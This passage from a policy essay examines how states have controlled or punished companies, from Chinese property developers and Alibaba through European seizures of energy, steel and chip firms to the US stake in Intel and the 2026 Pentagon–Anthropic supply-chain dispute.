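The state had separated the work from the company, much as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. Another contractor could finish a half-built tower, so the state did not need to save Evergrande's owners. Foreign bondholders had claims on a parent company that owned little the liquidators could sell. Rules issued in August 2026 go further by letting banks pay out the mortgage on a pre-sold home only after the builder has completed the project, according to China Economic Review's *PROPERTY REVIEW* (2026). Future buyers will be safer, but small developers that relied on getting their money early may not survive.

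### Vanke and Huafa

The biggest shareholder of Vanke, another of the largest developers, is a state-owned company, Shenzhen Metro. In March 2024 China's cabinet coordinated bank support for Vanke. The Financial Express' *Chinese regulators ask large banks to step up support for Vanke* (2024) called this a rare intervention by the central government. In January 2025 Vanke's chairman and chief executive resigned, and officials from Shenzhen took over the management. Shenzhen Metro lent Vanke about 30 billion yuan over the following year.

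The support then became less generous. In January 2026 authorities reportedly told Vanke to prepare a debt restructuring plan (Trivium China, *Authorities reportedly tell Vanke to prepare debt restructuring plan*, 2026). That month the holders of a 2 billion yuan note agreed to take 40% of their money and wait a year for the rest. In December Vanke offered them only 5% of what remained and asked for three more years (Yicai Global, *China Vanke Seeks to Extend Onshore Bond for Second Time*, 2026).

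The state also helped in a less visible way. In September regulators asked some banks not to classify overdue Vanke loans as bad, China Economic Review reported, citing Reuters. Vanke owed 351 billion yuan, about 72% of it to banks. The request protected the banks' accounts more than their money, because a bank that will recover only 60 of the 100 yuan it lent has lost 40 however it classifies the loan. Vanke's shares rose almost 25% in three trading days, to 3.81 yuan, still only about an eighth of their price in early 2021. Like TEPCO's shareholders, Vanke's had lost most of their investment but still owned their shares.

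Zhuhai Huafa, a property and industrial group mostly owned by the city of Zhuhai, did better. It had $62 billion in debt when it missed payments on two loans in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *China property woes strain Guangdong government-owned group's US$62 billion debt* (2026). The city quickly arranged a rescue of more than 40 billion yuan, as reported in BOFIT's *The multi-year collapse of China's real estate sector claims a new victim* (2026).

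Privately owned Evergrande went into liquidation, while Vanke, which is partly state-owned, got more time, and state-owned Huafa got money. State ownership probably explains some of this, but Evergrande had also committed an enormous fraud, and Country Garden, another private giant, survived its default by restructuring its debts. Huafa's rescue covers only about a tenth of what it owes. Its missed payments set off the largest sell-off of Chinese corporate debt in two years, according to RTP's *Problemas financeiros do grupo estatal Huafa penalizam mercados de crédito chineses* (2026). By December, investors were withdrawing money from savings products, and weaker borrowers were finding credit harder to get (Wang, *China's Wealth Products Face Redemption Pressure as Developer Debt Fears Mount*, 2026). Investors had evidently been relying on an implicit guarantee for state-owned firms and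 were no longer sure how much it covered.

### What the campaign cost

Researchers writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) estimated that antitrust action reduced Alibaba's value by 8.6% to 18.2%, after allowing for market movements. They used an event study, the method Veronesi and Zingales applied to the American bank rescues.

Some of that was probably not a cost to China. Alibaba had allegedly punished merchants who also sold on other sites, so if investors expected it to lose business to rivals, part of its owners' loss was a gain for others. But investors also feared that regulators would move on to other companies. In December 2020, two days of selling took about $200 billion off the value of large Chinese technology firms, according to TIME's *China's Tech Crackdown Drives $200 Billion Selloff* (2020).

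The effect on new firms is more worrying, since helping them was one of the campaign's aims. Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, studied the antitrust guidelines for online platforms that China issued in February 2021. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in markets that the guidelines cover with the change in similar markets that they don't. For example, if investments fall from 100 to 60 in the covered markets and from 100 to 80 in the others, the estimated effect is a loss of 20. The later version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, reports that venture capital investment fell in the affected markets and fewer start-ups entered them.

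This is better evidence than share prices, but it probably reflects the effect of the whole campaign rather than the guidelines alone. Didi's punishment came five months later and would have frightened investors in the same markets. The government was also steering money towards chips and other hardware, which could have made the unaffected markets look healthier than they otherwise would have.

The property slump was far more expensive. Developers invested about 14.8 trillion yuan in 2021 and 8.3 trillion in 2025. The drop of 6.5 trillion equals 5.7% of China's output in 2021, or about 1.4 percentage points a year over four years. This is only a rough guide to the drag on growth, because it includes spending on land, which adds nothing to output, and leaves out furniture sales, lost household wealth and the land income that local governments used to spend. The red lines did not cause all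 of the drop. China had also built too many homes in many cities, and its population had begun to shrink. In the first eight months of 2026, property investment was still falling by almost 20% a year.

### Why the state eased off

When regulators fined Ant in July 2023, they said they had corrected most of the problems in platform companies' financial business (Fan, 2023, *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*). They promised "normalised supervision" from then on. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, with Jack Ma in the audience. A law to promote the private economy, which took effect that May, promises private firms equal treatment and forbids officials to impose unlawful fines. Enforcement of the red lines also weakened, and in January 2026 Chinese media reported that many developers no longer had to send regulators their ratios every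 month.

In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the Communist Party has come to put its own political survival ahead of growth. It places party cells in private firms, buys small stakes in them and expects loyalty from their owners. China showed the same priorities abroad when it blocked chip exports during its 2025 dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia. On this view, the party could be friendlier to owners in 2023 because they had learned to obey.

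In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang emphasizes the state's mistakes. She describes agencies that watch for signals from the top leaders. While the leaders favour an industry, regulators leave it alone and problems build up. Once the signal changes, agencies compete to look tough and tend to go too far, and neither courts nor companies can restrain them. The leaders learn late how much damage this has done, then reverse course, and regulation becomes lax again.

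The timing supports Zhang's account. The economy grew by only 3% in 2022, and urban youth unemployment exceeded 20% by the spring of 2023. Strict pandemic controls caused much of that weakness, but it still gave leaders a reason to want private investment back. The state's limited concessions fit the other account better. Ma did not get his votes back, Didi did not return to New York, and Hui received his life sentence three years after the supposed retreat.

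The two accounts are compatible because they concern different things the state depended on. It could keep the existing payment system and ride-hailing network running, and construction of the half-built flats going, while it punished the owners, but it could not order entrepreneurs to start new companies or families to buy new flats. Its promises to those entrepreneurs and families have the same time-inconsistency problem as a promise of "no bailouts", and the courts that would have to enforce the 2025 law answer to the party.

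## 2022–2026: states take control of energy, steel and chip firms

Ant and Didi did most of their business in China, so their owners had little to threaten the government with. From 2022, European governments took control of several foreign-owned companies, and some of the owners could retaliate. Unlike the American presidents who seized mines and factories in the 1940s, these governments were not at war, although Germany was reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

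| Firm | What the state did | What the owner controlled elsewhere | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania (gas), April 2022 | Trusteeship, then nationalization | The gas itself | Continued with costlier gas |
| Rosneft Deutschland (oil refining), September 2022 | Trusteeship | Crude oil; its home state controls a pipeline | Continued, with less oil at first |
| Uniper (gas), 2022 | Bought the company | Very little | Continued with costlier gas |
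| British Steel, April 2025 | Gave it orders, then nationalized it | Very little | Continued, but below target |
| Nexperia (chips), September 2025 | Blocked major decisions; a court removed the chief executive | The main packaging plant | Exports from China stopped for weeks |

### Trusteeship in Germany

Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, supplied about half of Germany's gas before the war in Ukraine. Its subsidiary Gazprom Germania also ran storage sites in Germany, including one at Rehden with about a fifth of the country's gas storage capacity. Rehden was almost empty in the spring of 2022. At the end of March, Gazprom tried to hand the subsidiary to an obscure Russian company, which ordered it liquidated. On April 4 the German government put Gazprom Germania under trusteeship instead.

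In a trusteeship, the state runs a firm it does not own. The trustee, in this case Germany's energy network regulator, casts the shareholders' votes, so it can replace the managers and block asset sales. The owner keeps the shares and a claim to whatever they are worth when the trusteeship ends. The April order relied on foreign trade law. In May, parliament gave the government a standing power to place any company running critical energy infrastructure in trusteeship for six months at a time if supply was at risk.

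The trustee now controlled the storage sites, but the gas still came from Gazprom. In May Russia banned deliveries to Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices. Germany lent the company about €10 billion to keep it going. In November the government cancelled Gazprom's shares and issued new ones to itself, so that Gazprom would not benefit from any recovery German taxpayers had financed.

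Germany treated Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, more cautiously. Rosneft's German business had about 12% of the country's refining capacity, including most of a refinery at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. The government put the business under trusteeship in September 2022, and Germany's highest administrative court upheld the decision the following March. Three years later the government was still renewing the trusteeship every six months. Schwedt now gets some of its oil from Kazakhstan through a pipeline that crosses Russia. Expropriating Rosneft might have led Russia to close that pipeline, whereas a trusteeship leaves Rosneft owning assets it could still lose.

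Uniper, Germany's biggest gas importer, had an owner willing to cooperate, but it was running out of money. It had promised gas to local utilities and manufacturers at fixed prices, and Russia began cutting deliveries to it in June 2022. An importer that has sold gas at €30 a megawatt-hour and must replace it at €180 loses €150 on each megawatt-hour. If Uniper had stopped delivering, its customers would have had to pay the higher price, and some of them might have failed too.

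A trustee could have given Uniper orders but not covered its losses, so Germany bought new shares in the company and the stake of its main owner, the Finnish power company Fortum. It paid €1.70 a share for both, down from around €40 at the start of the year. Fortum had spent about €7 billion on its stake and got about €500 million for it. It did much better as a creditor, because Uniper repaid its €4 billion loan and it was released from a €4 billion guarantee. The state put in €13.5 billion of capital in total, and Uniper paid back about €2.6 billion in March 2025.

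### A one-day law for British Steel

The Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. The company's works at Scunthorpe, in northern England, has Britain's last two working blast furnaces, which are used to make new steel from iron ore. In March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day, rejected a £500 million government grant towards cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close the blast furnaces.

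Officials advised ministers on March 28 not to stop the closure, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). They had no budget or legal power to intervene, and no strong evidence that intervening would be worth the money. Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials had been cancelled and cargoes diverted. Restarting a blast furnace that has gone cold is difficult and expensive, so a decision that could have waited until June now had to be made within days.

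The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day, Saturday, April 12. The act lets a minister order a steelmaker to keep a plant in England running, and tell it whom to hire and which suppliers to pay. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can do anything the company could do, and can enter the site by force. Managers who disobey without a reasonable excuse risk two years in prison.

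Jingye kept all of British Steel's shares, but the government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the company's accounts. British Steel had an interim chief executive within two days. On April 25 it was one day away from reaching its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but supplies then recovered. Jingye had been able to interrupt deliveries, but the government could buy ore on the world market, and the furnaces, rolling mills and the people who ran them were all in Britain.

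By June 18, 2026, the government had provided £555 million to keep the plant open, and in September it was still spending £1.3 million a day, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). Officials had estimated in January 2025 that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million in lost output over five years. At £1.3 million a day, the state's spending would pass that figure around the end of 2026. The comparison shows why officials had hesitated, although the two sums measure different things and closure would have had other costs, including an estimated £300 million for the national railway company.

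It is also doubtful that the works was indispensable. Officials concluded in 2023 that the national security arguments for keeping blast furnaces were "not substantiated", and the railway company had stockpiled about a year's supply of track. According to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*, Peter Kyle, the business secretary, argued that if other countries supplied all of Britain's premium steel, they "could hold us hostage". Yet British mills already met less than 30% of the country's demand for their products in 2024. The best argument for acting in April 2025 was that a sudden shutdown would have been hard to reverse, which justified delaying closure but not necessarily keeping the furnaces for good.

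Under the 2025 act, British Steel or other companies in Jingye's group would have to repay whatever the state spent using its takeover powers. In the Pewee coal case, by contrast, Justice Black had wanted the government to bear the losses of a mine it ran. The National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel could repay the money. Production was below target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old, and the government had avoided investing in anything the company might not need under its long-term plan.

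Ministers could run the works but not sell it. They could not agree a sale with Jingye on acceptable terms, according to the UK Government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*. On July 16, 2026, the day after a second law took effect, they nationalized British Steel. An independent valuer will decide on compensation, which a minister told the Commons "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion (Kirka, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*, 2026).

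Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty and may take Britain to arbitration (Jingye 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The British Steel Takeover and the UK-China Bilateral Investment Treaty* explains that the treaty, in force since 1986, covers both expropriation and measures with the same effect. Jingye could therefore argue that it lost its investment in April 2025, while it still held the shares. But the earlier date may not help much, since British Steel was already losing money heavily.

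China's foreign ministry warned that the British Steel case would affect how Chinese investors see Britain, according to Semafor's *British Steel saga dents UK-China ties* (2026). The UK government still planned to acquire another steelmaker in September, after a private deal failed, according to Eastern Eye's *UK Government to Acquire Speciality Steel UK* (2026).

### Why the Dutch could not control Nexperia's output

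Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each. A car can contain hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2018 and 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which nobody had used before. His order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, know-how or staff abroad, or replacing its managers, without his approval. He feared that Zhang was shifting technology and production to China. The order did not transfer the company's shares to the state or stop production.

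The next day, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives, who accused him of making Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned. Wingtech denied this. The court soon put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US trade restrictions on Wingtech.

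Nexperia's owner no longer controlled the head office, but most of the chips still had to pass through China. Nexperia's European factories, mainly in Hamburg, make wafers that each hold thousands of chips. Carmakers can't use the chips until workers have cut up the wafer, sealed each chip in a case with metal contacts, and tested it. Nexperia did about 70% of this packaging in China, mostly at its plant in Dongguan.

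On October 4 China banned exports from the Chinese plant. The plant's managers told staff to ignore instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, which stopped sending the plant wafers later that month. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned of shortages. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a new part before using it, which can take months.

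After President Trump met Xi Jinping on October 30, China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. Zhang remained out because the court's measures were separate. In February 2026, the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

Both sides have since gone to court in their own countries. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) that a Dongguan court had frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $300 million) and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said its daily operations would continue as before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported that Nexperia demanded $2 billion in November from Wingtech and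 others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China.

On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed it, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

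Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Dutch government may have got part of what it wanted, since the European factories and their technology stayed where they were. But its order, which was meant to keep chips available in an emergency, helped cause a shortage. The British government could replace Jingye's ore within days, but a packaging plant that handles most of a company's chips would take far longer to replace.

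### The American stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that makes the most advanced processors in its own factories. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later and kept his job. On August 22 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the government, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion.

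The government bought its Intel shares with $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. It paid $20.47 a share, while the market price was $24.80. Intel's owners therefore gave up shares worth $10.7 billion for money they had hoped to get for nothing, although they could not be sure of getting it because the grants depended on Intel's progress with its factories.

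The stake gives the government little power over Intel's managers. The government has no board seat and must vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It also received warrants to buy roughly another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but it can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business within five years. At the end-of-2025 share price of about $37, using the warrants would earn the government about $4.1 billion at the other owners' expense. The warrants therefore discourage the owners from selling the factories, but they don't penalize Intel for crimes or missed deliveries.

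As at TEPCO, owning shares gives the state a reason to be lenient. At $37 a share, its stake in Intel was worth about $16 billion, so a prosecution that cut the share price by a fifth would cost the state $3.2 billion on paper, more than most corporate fines bring in. Officials could ignore a paper loss, but a president who has boasted of a profit probably would not. The same conflict could arise if the government took stakes in AI developers, as some people have proposed. The original grants arguably gave the state more leverage over Intel than the shares do, because it could hold back each payment until the company had built what it promised.

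## 2025–2026: AI developers and the American government

Less than three months after the American government became a shareholder in Intel, an executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that the government might also help AI developers borrow. A few months later, the Pentagon tried to punish a rival developer, Anthropic, for refusing its terms.

### The word "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government would help pay for its data centres. She spoke of a "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same chips. Within hours, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure.

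The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. The United States had at least five major developers, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

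These denials did not rule out other kinds of help. In October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Altman also said the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which would have lowered OpenAI's costs indirectly.

As with the banks, a guarantee would help the owners even if the state never paid out. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on $50 billion of loans from 9% to 5% would save them $2 billion a year.

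### Whether rivals would be enough

People who think AI developers are becoming too big to fail point mostly to the money that depends on them. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticized the industry, warned of an AI bailout worse than the bank rescues of 2008. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the government was already bailing out the industry with public money and favourable rules because officials considered it strategic.

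Sacks and Altman had a good answer for the failure of a single company, since its customers could switch to a competitor. A bankrupt developer would also resemble Penn Central more than a bank, because most of its lenders can't demand their money back immediately. A court could therefore keep the data centres running, although a developer still losing money would need new loans, as General Motors did in 2009.

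The case against a bailout is weaker if the developers fail together. They buy similar chips and rely on many of the same investors, so whatever ruined one might leave the others unable to take on its customers. On November 24, less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of the country's economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. A government that wanted to justify a rescue would probably use the same argument, though Sacks wasn't offering one.

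### Charity hazard

In the interview that contributed to the dispute, Altman had called the government the likely insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack, and that he didn't want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. But a company that expects the state to pay after a catastrophe has less reason to buy insurance. Economists call this charity hazard, a form of moral hazard first discussed in connection with floods.

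The evidence from floods is mixed. In 2000, Mark Browne and Robert Hoyt didn't find that Americans bought less flood insurance where the government had paid more disaster aid. A 2018 study by Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, which better separated cause from effect, found that federal grants to households reduced average cover by $4,000 to $5,000 the following year.

For an AI developer, the hazard adds to a problem that exists even without public aid. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $600 million a year would halve that chance.

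| Who bears the damage | Loss in an accident | Yearly saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Owners, if the company goes bankrupt | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Owners, if the state pays most claims and keeps the company open | $10 billion | $50 million |

The measure is worth its cost to society, but the owners would decline it even if they expected no rescue, because they can't lose more than the company. The prospect of a rescue widens the gap between their interests and society's. It also reduces what they would sensibly pay for insurance, since they have only $10 billion to protect.

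Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the company had to insure the full $200 billion at a price that reflected the risk, the measure would cut its premium by about $1 billion a year and pay for itself. But insurers have little data to set such a price, and no private insurer could cover a loss that large. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout therefore proposed that the government insure developers and charge them according to experts' estimates of the risk.

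Actual cover is tiny by comparison. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. The low cover is poor evidence of charity hazard, because insurers were reluctant to sell more. TEPCO also had little accident cover, though, and the Japanese state ended up organizing the compensation.

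### Stakes, takeovers and promises

The Intel purchase gave supporters of public ownership a model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. Such a fund could hold shares in AI developers and in companies that use their products. It would spread the gains but create the same conflict of interest as the Intel stake.

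Nationalization came up more often as a warning. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said in March that AI companies would invite it if they both eliminated office jobs and refused to help the military. Convergence Analysis, a research group, had argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government was more likely to control developers through contracts, security rules and export controls than to buy them. Events in 2026 fit that forecast fairly well.

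Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed for assurances against a bailout and wrote to Altman about OpenAI's finances in January 2026. By early December Congress had not passed a law to take stakes in AI developers, nationalize them or forbid bailing them out. Sacks made his promise in a social media post, which a later official could ignore.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Unlike a company seeking help, Anthropic could afford to lose the government's business. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of its quarrel with the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

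Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The company couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

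That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

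On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers would never claim a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might deem it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

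Lin thought the second threat undermined the first, because it treated the company as essential rather than dangerous. The two threats could both make sense, since a state has most to fear from an unreliable supplier when it can't do without it. But an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying him, so Hegseth was more likely trying to win a negotiation. He never carried out the second threat, so it is still unclear how far the act reaches.

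### A ban with six months' notice

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude.

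The war with Iran began the day after the ban. The Pentagon had been using Claude to analyse intelligence through the Maven system, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11 officials still had classified work to move and hoped to finish by October. The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

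Replacing the supplier therefore took about seven months, although OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In the Halden example, a seven-month outage would have done far more harm than the punishment was worth. The Pentagon avoided one because it could keep using the supplier while punishing it.

The military did not have to rely only on Anthropic's goodwill to keep using Claude. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had installed it. The owner of a power station can cut off electricity the same day, but an installed model keeps working without its developer. The military would still have needed Anthropic for better versions, so its dependence would have grown as the installed copy became outdated.

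Parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic after Hegseth formally declared it a risk on March 3. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with applications in cybersecurity.

### Two laws and two courts

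Hegseth had declared the company a risk under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended the government's measures, March 26 | Refused to suspend the label, April 8 |
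| Judgment | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25 |

In April the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover. It weighed them against the harm of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a war, and called the company's risk "relatively contained". The judges also pointed to evidence that the dispute had brought Anthropic new customers, including Amodei's remark to his staff that its app had reached second place in the app store.

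Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the 2010 law did not let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government had changed its explanation during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

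One of Anthropic's arguments, based on the 1952 steel ruling, was that Trump had no power to order the whole government to stop buying from the company. Lin found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. The steel owners had been defending property they already held, and it is harder for a company to claim a right to future sales.

In September the appeals court upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

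The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court thought the government had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth made the punishment depend on that term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the label. The contract term can explain why Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, but not why the government tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for purposes unrelated to the military.

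Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The label was still in force in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

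### Who may refuse a lawful use

The government holds that a supplier may refuse to sell to it, but may not sell and keep a veto over how the product is used. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure an essential system will be available.

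The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could not sensibly plan around such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to it.

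Anthropic replied that it had never tried to stop a particular operation and that both limits were in its terms from the start. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, agreed that the 2018 law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

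The government's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to do so. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, because the same limits would apply there. But it is no reason to interfere with the company's other business.

Anthropic's contract could bring in at most an average of $100 million a year, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries. Under the label that remains, military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can use it elsewhere. The courts have let the government stop buying from Anthropic but have blocked the much larger penalty, at least while the appeals continue.

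Other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Henderson warned that whoever replaced the company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also called the decision troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

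The government's power to punish a supplier depends on having another one to buy from, as the Air Force did when it took launches away from Boeing in 2003. If the Pentagon excludes one AI developer and scares off others, the ones that remain will be harder to punish.

### Nineteen days without the strongest models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

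An executive order that month had asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their top models, and had stated that it did not require licenses. Lawfare's analysis concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The withdrawal was therefore not necessarily a punishment for the quarrel with the Pentagon, although it affected the same company.

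Customers who had built products on the two models lost access to both, including customers with no connection to the military. They could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's, but either way they had to test their software again. Nobody has published a reliable total for what this cost them.

The loss to Anthropic's owners could not have exceeded about $2.4 billion, the company's estimated revenue for 19 days, and must have been much smaller because its other models stayed on sale. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, about 47% more than in the second. That implies roughly $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $127 million a day. The company still made an operating profit that quarter.

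The government could use export controls immediately, while the dispute over the supply chain labels was still in court nine months after it began. Export controls were also less targeted. The Pentagon label affected one customer, which had chosen to give up Claude, but the June order took the best models away from customers who wanted to keep them.

The government could take both measures because other developers sold comparable models. Anthropic's treatment is therefore weak evidence of how the government would treat a developer with no close rival, or several developers that refused the same demand together.

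## Whether AI-run production would be protected in the same way

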